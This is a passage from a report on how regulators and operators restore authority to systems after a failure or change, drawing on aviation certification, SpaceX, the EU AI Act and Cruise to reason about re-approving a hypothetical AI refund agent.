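Engineers can often argue that a repair affects only one part of a system, in which case each part has its own record. If separate programs verify the customer, check eligibility and make the payment, and the engineers change only the eligibility program, the other two can keep their records. One reason to think this sensible, given by Daniels and Tudor, is that faults cluster. In one library of numerical software, about 80% of the components had no known defect. A failure in one component is therefore a reason to expect more faults there than elsewhere.

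Showing that the parts are separate is harder. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working. Ladkin and Littlewood also repeat a story about Linux, which leaves a piece of memory uncleared at start-up because its random-number generator uses the contents. Someone cleared the memory to tidy up, and the generator stopped working properly.

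Separation is most valuable when one of the parts is a simple safeguard. Littlewood and Rushby studied systems in which a complex main channel does the work and a simple second channel can only bring the system to a safe state. Let A be the chance that the main channel fails dangerously on a given case, B the chance that the safeguard contains any fault at all, and S the chance that a shared cause defeats both. The chance of a dangerous failure is then at most

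S + (1 − S) × A × B

In the chapter's example, A and B are both 1 in 1,000 and S is 1 in 100,000, which gives about 1 in 91,000. If engineers rebuild the main channel and the assessor gives it no credit, A becomes 1 and the result is still about 1 in 990. A retailer with a safeguard like this could discard the agent's record and keep most of the assurance it needs, provided that the repair did not touch the safeguard or create a new shared cause. But a value as low as 1 in 1,000 for B requires a safeguard simple enough for engineers to prove correct. A check on payment amounts might qualify, though it wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong person.

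### The same answers to old cases

After rewriting the agent's instructions, the engineers may not be able to identify any part that is unchanged, but they can still rerun the old cases. If the repaired agent gives the same answer as the old one on all 5,999 clean cases, an assessor with a uniform prior can be 99% confident that the two versions disagree on fewer than about 1 case in 1,300.

The repaired agent can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so its failure rate is at most the old agent's failure rate plus the rate of disagreement. This argument can put the repaired agent's failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only if the old agent fails less than once in about 4,300 cases. The rerun therefore supports a useful claim about the repaired agent, but a weaker one than the old record supported about the old agent.

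The calculation also assumes that the engineers did not tune the repair to pass these same cases, and that future requests will resemble past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood show how easily the second assumption can fail. Some critical software stops doing its normal job and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating record will probably contain no example of that combination. Two versions could therefore agree on every recorded case, and one of them would still stop working if a new customer's data included the combination.

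### The same maker and process

The loosest test gives credit even to a complete replacement if the same team built it by the same methods. Littlewood and colleagues describe a formal version that analysts have proposed for safety-critical systems, including in the nuclear industry. It treats each system's failure rate as a random draw from a distribution that describes the team's work, and estimates that distribution from the records of earlier systems. They see two drawbacks. The assessor has to state detailed beliefs about the distribution before seeing any data, and the earlier systems have to be comparable, which is hard to show if they served different industries.

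Evidence from a team's earlier agents also accumulates slowly, because each agent counts as only one example of the team's work, even if it has handled a million refunds. If 18 of 20 earlier agents met the retailer's standard, then under a uniform prior the next one has an 86% chance of meeting it, which is encouraging but well short of 99%.

Daniels and Tudor give a much stronger example. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and in nearly 30 years of experience with the main standard for airborne software, no passenger aircraft had been lost because software developed to that standard failed to meet its requirements. But several accidents involved software that met unsafe requirements. The record of a process is therefore good evidence only about the kinds of mistake it is designed to catch.

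### When the surroundings change

A system's record can lose its relevance even if no one changes the system. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused software from Ariane 4. One function kept running for a period that made sense only for an older launch sequence. On Ariane 5 it produced an error that set off a chain of computer failures, and the rocket destroyed itself. A study of how the new rocket would operate could have found the problem.

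The Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia is a harder case. Its designers expected it to defend against aircraft for hours at a time, but the army kept it running for days to defend against missiles. Its clock drifted a little further the longer it ran, and it failed to intercept an incoming missile. Ferrell and Ferrell think this would have been hard to detect beforehand, because the software worked as specified until its users put it to a different use.

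A repair to one system can also change the conditions another works in. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one company's program scores the risk of surgery and another company's alarm uses the score to decide how closely to watch each patient. The first company recalibrates its program and makes it more accurate. The scores now mean something different, so the alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The refund agent would be in the same position if the retailer's payment provider changed how it reports order totals.

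### Going back to an earlier version

The retailer could reinstall an earlier approved version of the agent instead of repairing the current one. This rollback restores a configuration that already has a track record, and it works well if a later update introduced the fault. It doesn't remove a fault that the earlier version also had.

Suppose the retailer had updated the agent after 5,000 clean cases, and the $1,900 error came 1,000 cases later. Before looking at the record, the engineers think the fault is equally likely to have come with the update or to have been there from the start. If one case in 1,000 triggers the fault, the 5,000 clean cases leave about a 0.7% chance that the old version had it. If only one case in 6,000 triggers it, the chance is still 30%. Replaying the failed request on the old version would give a more direct answer.

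An old version without the fault may no longer work properly with the systems around it. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The software reused a flag that had once switched on an abandoned trading function, and the eighth server still ran the old code. Incoming orders triggered the old function on that server, which began sending huge numbers of unwanted trades. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, this made the problem worse, because the same orders now triggered the old function on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

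The retailer should therefore check what else has changed since the old version last ran and reconsider why it approved that version. If the original tests missed a fault that the update merely exposed, the old approval deserves less confidence than it did when the retailer gave it.

### How approval rules draw the line

Aviation authorities judge airborne software mainly by how its makers developed and checked it, usually against the industry standard DO-178C. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), unmodified software can keep its original approval in a new installation if its past use and assurance level are acceptable. If the developer modifies it, a change impact analysis must establish how far the change reaches and "what verification is required", and the developer then repeats only that verification.

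The analysis must cover the effects of a change as well as the change itself. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists new versions of tools, different processors, interfaces and configuration data among the things to examine, along with parts of the software that the change affects but does not alter. An applicant can also reuse an approved development process for new software, unless the process has known deficiencies. If problems in service reveal such a deficiency, the developer must correct the process before modifying or reusing the software. A failure can therefore reduce the credit given to the developer's process as well as to the software.

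Developers can also ask for credit from past operation, which aviation calls product service history. Ferrell and Ferrell explain that under DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, this history had to cover "a contiguous period of time" in a known environment, with every failure on record. Because the period had to be contiguous, an applicant could not leave out the bad months. If some users installed a patch and others didn't, the applicant had to divide the history by version and count only the history of versions that clearly resembled the one up for approval. Of 10,000 copies in use, perhaps only ten operate in a relevant way. But Ferrell and Ferrell note that DO-178B did not say when a change should restart the clock. Some statistical models restart it after a major change, and others adjust for the change and keep counting.

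IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes a similar argument called "proven in use", which applies to a specific configuration. Daniels and Tudor reprint a table from its guidance in which a system that acts on demand needs 4,600 failure-free demands for 99% confidence at one of the standard's safety levels. That is almost exactly the length of the refund agent's probation. A history from the same version in the same use carries over in full, but after a change the developer has to justify keeping it or collect a new one. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the pattern of future inputs must be identical to the recorded one. According to the chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's work, such conditions are so demanding that the guidance is nearly useless for most software.

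The corresponding standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, is more flexible about what counts as the same component. A component can qualify if it is identical to one already in use or has a very high degree of commonality with it. At the highest safety level, the required history is about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, even though the standard requires only 70% confidence. Few makers of a newly repaired part could collect that many hours again, so qualifying depends largely on persuading an assessor that the repaired part has enough in common with the old one.

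The US changed product rule for aircraft, 14 CFR 21.101, sets which edition of the safety rules a changed design must meet. A company that changes an approved aircraft must normally show that the change and every area it affects meet the rules in force on the day the company applies for approval. Unaffected areas and changes that are not significant can stay under the older rules. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The second condition would suit a demoted system, since a failure can reveal that an assumption was false before anyone has changed anything. A sufficiently extensive change requires a new certificate, but the threshold is high. Boeing has kept several generations of the 737 on a certificate that dates from 1967.

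US medical-device law lets a manufacturer settle the question beforehand. Its application for approval can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes specific future modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those modifications under the existing approval, without a new application, but it must still run the tests it promised. A retailer could likewise agree in advance which tests any rewrite of the agent's instructions has to pass, because it can expect some failure to lead to a rewrite even if it can't predict which one.

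The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, though a refund agent would probably not be one. As Schnurr explains, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment. Under the European Commission's general guide to product rules, however, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.

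The boundary is still unclear for common kinds of update. Schnurr's examples include a hiring tool that its user retrains on the latest year of applications, and one whose vendor replaces the underlying AI model. A provider can also influence where the boundary falls by describing a wide range of future changes in its first assessment. The requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. This amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

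### Seven flights of an unchanged rocket

In September 2016 a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket exploded on its launch pad during fuelling for an engine test. Falcon 9 rockets had flown 28 times by then. SpaceX traced the explosion to the helium vessels inside the oxygen tank and redesigned them. The company was also preparing to carry astronauts for NASA, and it continually improved its rockets. NASA required it to freeze the design of the crew version, including the new vessels, and to fly that configuration seven times before anyone went aboard. Ordinary satellite launches could count toward the seven. Astronauts first flew on the rocket in May 2020.

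Flights of earlier versions did not count towards the seven, but neither NASA nor SpaceX treated the Falcon 9 as an unknown rocket. Years of data on its engines and structure were still relevant. SpaceX did have to prove again that the old and new parts worked together in flight. Without the freeze, the seven successes might have come from seven slightly different rockets.

Seven successful flights are very weak evidence of reliability by themselves. A rocket that fails on one flight in ten has a 48% chance of completing seven without a failure, and an assessor who starts from a uniform prior would still put the chance of failure on the eighth at 11%. NASA also relied on engineering analysis, ground tests and a separate escape system, which SpaceX triggered in a test flight in January 2020. The seven flights were a check for problems the analysis had missed.

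NASA's policy for launching its own uncrewed missions explicitly allows this exchange. For its most valuable spacecraft, a rocket can qualify with 14 consecutive successes in a common configuration, or with as few as three flights if NASA examines the design much more closely. The retailer could likewise combine an investigation of the repair with a short frozen run afterward. A run of 500 refunds has a 99% chance of exposing the problem if the repair makes the agent fail once in 100 cases, but only a 39% chance if it makes the agent fail once in 1,000. The investigation would therefore have to rule out damage that causes these rarer failures.

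### Putting off repairs

If every change erases the record, an operator has a reason to leave known faults alone. Suppose the refund agent has its authority, and an engineer notices a fault that one case in 60,000 would trigger. At $1,900 per wrong payment, the fault costs about 3 cents a case. If fixing it required a new probation of 4,602 cases at $1 a review, the retailer would need about 145,000 refunds to recover the cost, leaving aside any other errors the reviewers catch. If the retailer required only 500 reviewed cases after a small and well-isolated repair, it would recover the cost after about 16,000 refunds.

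The operator may also save up repairs and release them together, so one probation covers them all. But a large bundle is harder to analyse than a single repair, and if the new version fails, the engineers have more changes to check.

These incentives are weaker after a demotion, because the agent has already lost its authority and the retailer can withhold it until the engineers repair the fault. They are strongest for faults that engineers find themselves before any harm occurs. These are the faults a retailer should most want them to report. A full restart is therefore easier to defend after a serious failure than after every change.

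The EU's transitional rules create a similar incentive on a larger scale. Under the July amendment, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a provider that redesigns a flawed system must then meet the requirements in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares providers from reassessing products that work well, but it makes thorough repairs more expensive than superficial ones.

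### A new name for an old system

An operator with a bad record may want to discard it. Some American trucking companies do this by closing after safety violations and registering again under another name. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that 18% of the new companies that showed signs of having done this were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new companies.

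The vendor of a demoted agent could likewise withdraw it and offer a "new" one built from mostly the same parts. Whether this helps the vendor depends on how the retailer treats the old record. The table shows how many more clean cases an agent needs if the retailer keeps its whole record, compared with the 4,602 that a newcomer needs.

| Record at demotion | Limit rule | Prediction rule (46-case target) | Newcomer |
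|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One failure in 6,000 cases | 635 | 3,229 | 4,602 |
| One failure in 1,000 cases | 5,635 | 8,229 | 4,602 |
| Three failures in 3,000 cases | 7,041 | 15,481 | 4,602 |

The refund agent would lose by changing its name, because its record is still better than a blank one, but the other two would gain. So keeping the whole record, the best protection against passing by repeated attempts, works only if the retailer can recognise an agent that returns under another name.

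Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people repeatedly meet random partners, and each can cooperate or cheat. They can see what a partner has done under the current name, but anyone can freely take a new one. If everyone trusted newcomers as much as established members, a cheat could regain that trust immediately by changing names. So newcomers must start with less trust than members in good standing, and the difference must be large enough to remove the advantage of starting again.

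Friedman and Resnick call this poor treatment of newcomers "paying dues." It falls on honest newcomers too, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats with new names. They prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this one. The poor treatment of newcomers is therefore a lasting drawback of letting people change their names freely.

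The dues in the retailer's case are the cases a new agent must complete on probation. Under the prediction rule, an agent that fails its first case needs 9,228 more. To remove any benefit from renaming after one failure, the retailer would have to require that many from every new agent. Each honest newcomer would then need about 154 more hours of review, and the agent with three failures would still gain from a new name. The retailer could instead cap the requirement for demoted agents at 4,602 cases. This would also remove the reason to rename, but it would let an agent with repeated failures keep trying until it passed by luck.

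Friedman and Resnick consider two other remedies. One is an entry fee, which allows people to trust newcomers immediately but excludes honest ones who expect to earn too little to justify it. The other is a free name that nobody can replace, which a trusted intermediary could issue once to each person without revealing who they are. A retailer has an easier task because it knows which companies it buys from. It can record failures by vendor and type of work, and require vendors to disclose which parts of a new agent come from an earlier one. A vendor with no history would still start with the full probation, but one that had only renamed its product would also start with its old failures on record.

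## How does aviation give authority back?

Airlines and regulators routinely withdraw authority and restore it, usually without anyone having been hurt. An airliner may lose permission to land itself in fog because one component failed, then regain it the next day. At the other extreme, the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months after two crashes. The table compares five cases.

| Case | Authority lost | New evidence required | Credit that survived |
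|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing system with a defect | Landing in very poor visibility | A repair, then a test or one good landing | Approval of the design and the airline |
| SriLankan Airlines' A320neo-family jets, 2018 | Flying more than 60 minutes from an airport | An audit of the airline's maintenance | Approval of the design; permission for shorter routes |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | All airline flights | A review of the changed systems and those around them; checks on each aircraft and crew | Approval of most other parts; experience with earlier 737s |
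| Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates | Final approval of each new aircraft | Eight months of results as good as the regulator's | Boeing's other delegated work |
| Pilot out of practice | Carrying passengers, or flying one aircraft type | A few landings, or retraining and a check | The licence and the hours flown |

### An automatic landing system with a defect

Many airliners can land themselves in weather too poor for the pilots to land by eye. Regulators divide such approaches into categories. In Category I, the pilots must abandon the landing if they can't see the runway or its lights by the time they descend to about 200 feet. Category II lowers that height to as little as 100 feet, and Category III lowers it further or removes it. An airline needs approval for Categories II and III, and each of its aircraft has a status showing which categories that aircraft may currently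 use.

The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) requires airlines to have procedures for lowering an aircraft's status and raising it again. A downgraded aircraft can still carry passengers but cannot make landings that depend on the suspect equipment. An aircraft also loses status if a mechanic without the right training has worked on its landing system, even if the work was sound.

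*Example Low Visibility Operations (LVO) All Weather Operations (AWOPS) Maintenance Procedures*, a page from the training company Sofema Online, describes how an aircraft might regain Category II status. A technician repairs or replaces the faulty unit and checks that it works. A specially qualified technician then tests the landing system on the ground and restores the status. If nobody with that qualification is available, the aircraft stays in Category I until it passes a simulated test or makes an automatic approach in better weather, when the pilots can see the runway and take over if needed.

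One good landing is very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails on one landing in ten would pass this test 90% of the time. It can be enough here because the mechanic has usually fitted another part of the same approved type. Evidence already exists for that configuration, so the landing only has to show that the mechanic did the job properly. A refund agent with rewritten instructions lacks that earlier evidence.

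The FAA is stricter about recurring defects. An aircraft with a chronic fault should stay downgraded until the airline has verified that the fix worked. If mechanics can't reproduce a fault and swap components between systems to find it, the FAA expects them to test the whole system or keep the aircraft out of low-visibility landings.

An aircraft can also lose its status without any fault. It normally needs one satisfactory automatic landing or ground check every 30 days to stay in Category III, or every six months to stay in Category II. Good results from the rest of the fleet don't usually count, because one aircraft's equipment can deteriorate while the others' stays sound. An airline whose systems have proved reliable can ask for longer intervals, but it still has to do the checks.

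Experience also shortens the test for a new approval. An airline with no low-visibility experience has to make 100 landings with the system, in weather no worse than Category I allows. At least 90% must succeed, and FAA inspectors should watch at least a tenth of the required landings. An airline that already has approval may need only 50 or 25 landings for a new aircraft or new equipment. A system that succeeds only 80% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of passing the 100-landing test, but a 10% chance of passing the 25-landing one. The FAA can accept the shorter test because it is only the first stage. A validation period follows, typically six months for a new operator, and the airline may have to operate under stricter visibility limits until it ends.

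### Long flights on two engines

A twin-engine aircraft can keep flying if one engine stops, but it must then reach an airport before the other fails. Without approval for extended operations (ETOPS), it generally has to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport. The US design rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix K to Part 25*, ties the permitted diversion time to how often engines shut down in flight. This rate is a 12-month rolling average across all aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine.

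The last column of the table gives the chance that the remaining engine also stops during the longest diversion, if the two failures are independent. The calculation for the final row uses a four-hour diversion.

| Permitted diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the second engine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, if listed corrections would bring it to 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
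| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The first row is an example of credit after a fix. A manufacturer whose engines shut down once in 20,000 hours can get 120-minute approval if it lists corrective actions that would reduce the rate to once in 50,000 hours. The FAA can give the approval before the fleet has flown long enough to show that the corrective actions work. For longer diversions, a manufacturer that misses the required rate can also add measures it has demonstrated would achieve that rate.

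Cutting the shutdown rate from 0.05 to 0.02 is demanding because it means preventing 60% of shutdowns. Repairs in past military programmes were 70% effective on average, so equally effective corrections would have to address the causes of about 86% of shutdowns.

But the manufacturer has much better evidence for such a promise than the retailer has. The fleet must normally have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours, which means about 12 shutdowns at the higher rate. Engineers can sort these by cause and work out how many each correction would have prevented, whereas the retailer has only one wrong payment to study. The fleet also flies enough to test the promise fairly soon. At the lower rate, five shutdowns would be expected in the next 250,000 hours. If the corrections did nothing, the chance of five or fewer would be only about 1.5%. The table shows the risk the FAA has accepted if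 the corrections fail completely: a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the second engine on a two-hour diversion, instead of 1 in 25,000.

The credit also depends on the corrections being in place. The manufacturer must list them in a document that sets out the approved configuration, maintenance and procedures. The finding that the design is suitable for long flights applies only to aircraft that meet that standard. A shutdown that the manufacturer can't explain doesn't need a correction, but it still counts in the rate.

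A manufacturer can also replace much of the flying with engineering evidence. Appendix K reduces the 250,000 engine-hours to 15,000 if the manufacturer meets a long list of requirements for design, testing and the correction of problems on its earlier aircraft. An engine type with a shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours has a 47% chance of running 15,000 hours without a shutdown, so that much flying is too little to establish the rate, and the approval rests mostly on the engineering evidence. If the manufacturer later changes an approved aircraft and doesn't need a new engine certificate, it can get permission to track and resolve problems only in the changed systems.

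Even when the aircraft's design has been approved, an airline needs its own permission to fly the long routes. SriLankan Airlines lost that permission in 2018. The aviation news service ch-aviation, citing Sri Lanka's *Sunday Times*, reported that one of the airline's A321neos had made an emergency landing in Bangkok that January after an engine shut down. Technicians had released the aircraft for flight even though they had detected debris in the engine's oil monitoring system. The engine's manufacturer had warned the airline on 5 January, 17 days before the emergency, but the airline didn't inspect the engine thoroughly until the 19th.

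Sri Lanka's regulator blamed the airline's maintenance and ruled out a manufacturing defect. It restricted all five of the airline's A320neo-family aircraft to routes within 60 minutes of an airport, because the same department maintained them all. The damaged aircraft was flying normally again by the end of January, but the restriction stayed. Follow-up audits found that the airline had not corrected its approach to maintenance. Flights to the Middle East and South-East Asia had to take longer routes along the Indian coast, and in February fewer than 70% of the airline's flights left on time.

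ch-aviation's *SriLankan Airlines regains A320/A321neo ETOPS certification* (2018) reports that the regulator lifted the restriction on 11 May after a maintenance audit that involved the manufacturer's representatives. By 20 May, only two of the five aircraft had resumed the long routes.

Flying the shorter routes without an engine shutdown could not have replaced the audit. If the five aircraft had each flown ten hours a day for 100 days, they would have accumulated 10,000 engine-hours. At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, they would still have had a 61% chance of completing those flights without one. The regulator knew which part of the airline had failed and could examine it directly.

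### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, wrong data from a single sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that pushes the nose down when the aircraft meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the crews could not regain control. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020.

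Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and to leave the pilots enough control to recover. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2020) classed this redesign as neither substantial nor significant under the changed product rule. The MAX therefore kept its certification basis (the set of rules its design has to meet), and the FAA needed new findings of compliance only for the areas that changed.

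The FAA looked beyond MCAS and re-examined the whole system that controls the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS moves. It found wires too close together to meet a 2007 safety rule. This fault was unrelated to the sensor data, but it too could have moved the stabilizer without a command. Boeing rerouted the wires in 12 areas of each aircraft. A joint review by the FAA and Boeing also found a very unlikely computer failure that pilots would have had to counter quickly, so Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the resulting wrong commands.

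EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, conducted its own review. The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that nobody had adequately drawn the agency's attention to MCAS as a new or critical function when it first accepted the aircraft. EASA traced the unsafe design to weaknesses in how Boeing assessed safety and documented its assumptions about pilots. Because the same weaknesses could have affected other systems, EASA extended its review to the rest of the flight controls and connected functions, including the autopilot and cockpit alerts. In the hazard assessments for six systems, it found no potentially unsafe conditions, but it found enough problems to question whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. EASA concluded that its concerns about how Boeing developed MCAS were "not an isolated case".

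EASA let the aircraft return to service once Boeing had dealt with the unsafe items, rather than discarding the approval of every part. It also required Boeing to improve its safety assessments for the next version, the 737-10, and later 737s. Boeing's methods lost more credit than the parts that EASA had now checked itself.

Regulators also considered the record of the previous generation, the 737 NG. The FAA judged that a crew could still fly safely if a faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, an alarm that vibrates the control column to warn of an imminent stall. It based this partly on how similar failures had turned out on the NG. EASA cited the NG's long service as a reason to think the cockpit alerts were not unsafe, although the investigations had exposed several weaknesses in them. EASA added new procedures before the MAX returned to service and required a full study of the alerts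 within 12 months.

The two regulators still disagreed about the false stick shaker alarm. EASA found that the original emergency procedure overloaded the crew, and allowed pilots to silence the alarm by pulling a circuit breaker. FAA crews tried this in 42 simulator tests and could not reach the breaker with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one evaluator had to leave his seat. The FAA concluded that pulling the breaker was riskier than letting the alarm continue. EASA also withheld part of the MAX's former authority, a type of high-precision approach, because EASA's simulator tests did not fully support it.

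Tests of the new software also showed why evidence has to be tied to the version tested. On a Boeing test flight, a warning light came on when it should not have because the two flight computers were receiving slightly different data, and Boeing revised the software again. An FAA board evaluated an early version and provisionally decided that pilots would need only ground training. After several more modifications, the board had to repeat the evaluation. This time, the FAA and the aviation authorities of Europe, Canada and Brazil decided that pilots needed simulator training too.

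FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and analysed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. As a random sample of ordinary flying, 4,000 hours would have been too few to show that the design was safe, because a design that crashes once in 100,000 hours has a 96% chance of completing them without a crash. The tests were valuable because Boeing and the regulators chose situations in which the old design was weak or the new one might be, such as a failed sensor or an approach to a stall.

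After regulators approved the redesign, each aircraft still had to meet further conditions before returning to service. EASA required new flight-control and display software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a flight without passengers for each aircraft, and a special training exercise for every crew. In the United States, the FAA approved each airline's training programme and inspected in person every new MAX built since the grounding, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The FAA's *N 8900.570*, a notice to its inspectors, also required them to document each airline's procedures for returning the aircraft to service. Before the grounding, airlines could sometimes fly passengers with one of the two flight-control computers out of order, but now both had to work.

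### Boeing's right to approve its own aircraft

Each new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA can let a manufacturer issue these certificates through an internal unit that represents the agency. Boeing lost this authority for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. Boeing is a company, not a machine, but the method the FAA used to return the authority would also suit an automated system.

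On 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) began letting Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that production quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. Boeing regained the full right to issue them on 20 July.

Suppose the FAA had instead returned the whole job in September and compared the next eight months with the previous eight. Any difference might have come from changes in the factory, since Boeing was increasing production over this period. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA raised its monthly limit on the MAX from 38 aircraft to 42 in 2025 and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026. With alternating weeks, a faster line or a new supplier affects both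 groups of aircraft about equally, so a consistent difference between the groups would point to whoever was issuing the certificates. Alternation also halved the number of aircraft at risk if Boeing's unit turned out to be careless.

The comparison has weaknesses. Boeing's staff knew whose week it was, so they could have taken more care in some weeks or held back a troublesome aircraft until the following week. Assigning individual aircraft at random would have made this harder. The FAA's announcement also gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large a difference the agency could have missed.

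Matching the FAA also doesn't prove that an inspection is good. In January 2024, a panel blew out in mid-air on a new Alaska Airlines MAX while the FAA was issuing all MAX certificates itself. Certification is the last stage of production, when it may be too late to see a mistake made during assembly. The FAA argued that returning the work to Boeing would free FAA inspectors to watch critical assembly stages and find problems earlier.

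The retailer could copy this method by letting the refund agent pay unaided on alternate days, then auditing the refunds from all days. But wrong payments are rare, so the test would need many refunds. If employees let through 1 wrong payment in 1,000 and the unaided agent made 2, the retailer would need about 23,000 refunds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Milder defects, such as misleading explanations to customers, are more common. If their rate doubled from 2% to 4%, about 1,100 refunds in each group would be enough. The FAA's comparison similarly used production findings rather than crashes. The retailer would still have to check whether mild defects and expensive ones rise and fall together, because they may not.

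### Pilots who have not flown recently

Pilots can lose authority without making a mistake, because the evidence of their skill gets old. Under the US rule, 14 CFR 61.57, a pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the same kind of aircraft in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. In a small aircraft, a pilot who falls short can usually make the missing take-offs and landings alone, then carry passengers the same day. The rule restricts flights on which a mistake would hurt other people, but still lets the pilot practise alone.

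To fly by instruments in cloud, a pilot must have completed six instrument approaches and some other exercises in the previous six months. A pilot who falls short has another six months to make up what is missing with practice, in a simulator or with a safety pilot on board. After that, only a formal proficiency check restores the right to fly in cloud.

Europe has a similar scale for type ratings, which qualify a pilot to fly a particular model of airliner and normally last a year. Pilots must always pass a check to renew an expired rating, and the guidance for training schools suggests how much teaching should come first:

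| Time since the rating expired | Suggested training |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | None |
| 3 months to 1 year | At least two sessions |
| 1 to 3 years | At least three sessions, covering the most important malfunctions |
| Over 3 years | The full initial course for that type |

Even after more than three years, the pilot restarts only the training on that model and keeps the licence and logged hours. Revocation, which US authorities use for serious violations, is closer to a full restart. The pilot normally has to wait a year and pass every test again, but earlier flying hours still count towards the experience required for a new licence.

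Elapsed time is a sensible measure for people because they forget. For the refund agent, the retailer should count the changes since the last good evidence and use elapsed time only as a reminder that some changes may have gone unnoticed.

### What transfers to software that changes often

In these cases, only the pilot who had been away for more than three years had to repeat the original qualification from the beginning. The authorities asked for new evidence about whatever the failure or lapse had put in doubt. Where possible, they collected it in conditions where another failure would do little harm: a landing in clear weather, a simulator, or a flight without passengers. This supports letting the refund agent handle ordinary refunds again before partial returns, if the engineers can show that the fault affected only partial returns.

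They could keep so much credit because an airline can say exactly which parts are in an aircraft and which version of the software it runs. A retailer may not know this about its agent, especially if an outside company supplies the model and updates it without notice. The rule for unqualified mechanics suggests a remedy. Any change from outside the approved process, even one that looked harmless, would automatically put the agent back under human approval until someone with the right authority had tested it.

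Aviation's timescale is harder to copy. A 12-month shutdown rate is informative because most of the fleet changes little during the year. If a supplier updates an agent every month, a 12-month failure rate mixes the results of 12 versions, and only a twelfth of the evidence comes from the latest. The retailer can freeze the agent during probation, as NASA required for the Falcon 9, or allow small changes after a shorter test and accept that its estimated failure probability partly reflects older versions.

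Software copies also fail together. SriLankan's aircraft returned to the long routes one by one, and a badly repaired landing system affects only one aircraft. If the retailer runs 50 identical copies of its agent, testing one is as good as testing them all, but a bad repair reaches all 50 at once. The retailer can get some of aviation's protection by sending only a tenth of its refunds to the reinstated version at first. If that version fails once in 100 cases, it would make about one wrong payment in the first 1,000 refunds instead of ten.

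## How have suspended self-driving cars returned to the road?

Self-driving cars in a fleet share software, so when one car fails badly, a regulator may take authority away from all of them. In California, companies earn that authority in stages. They test with a safety driver, then without one, and then offer rides to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for each stage and can suspend or restrict it.

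### Cruise returns to manual driving

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

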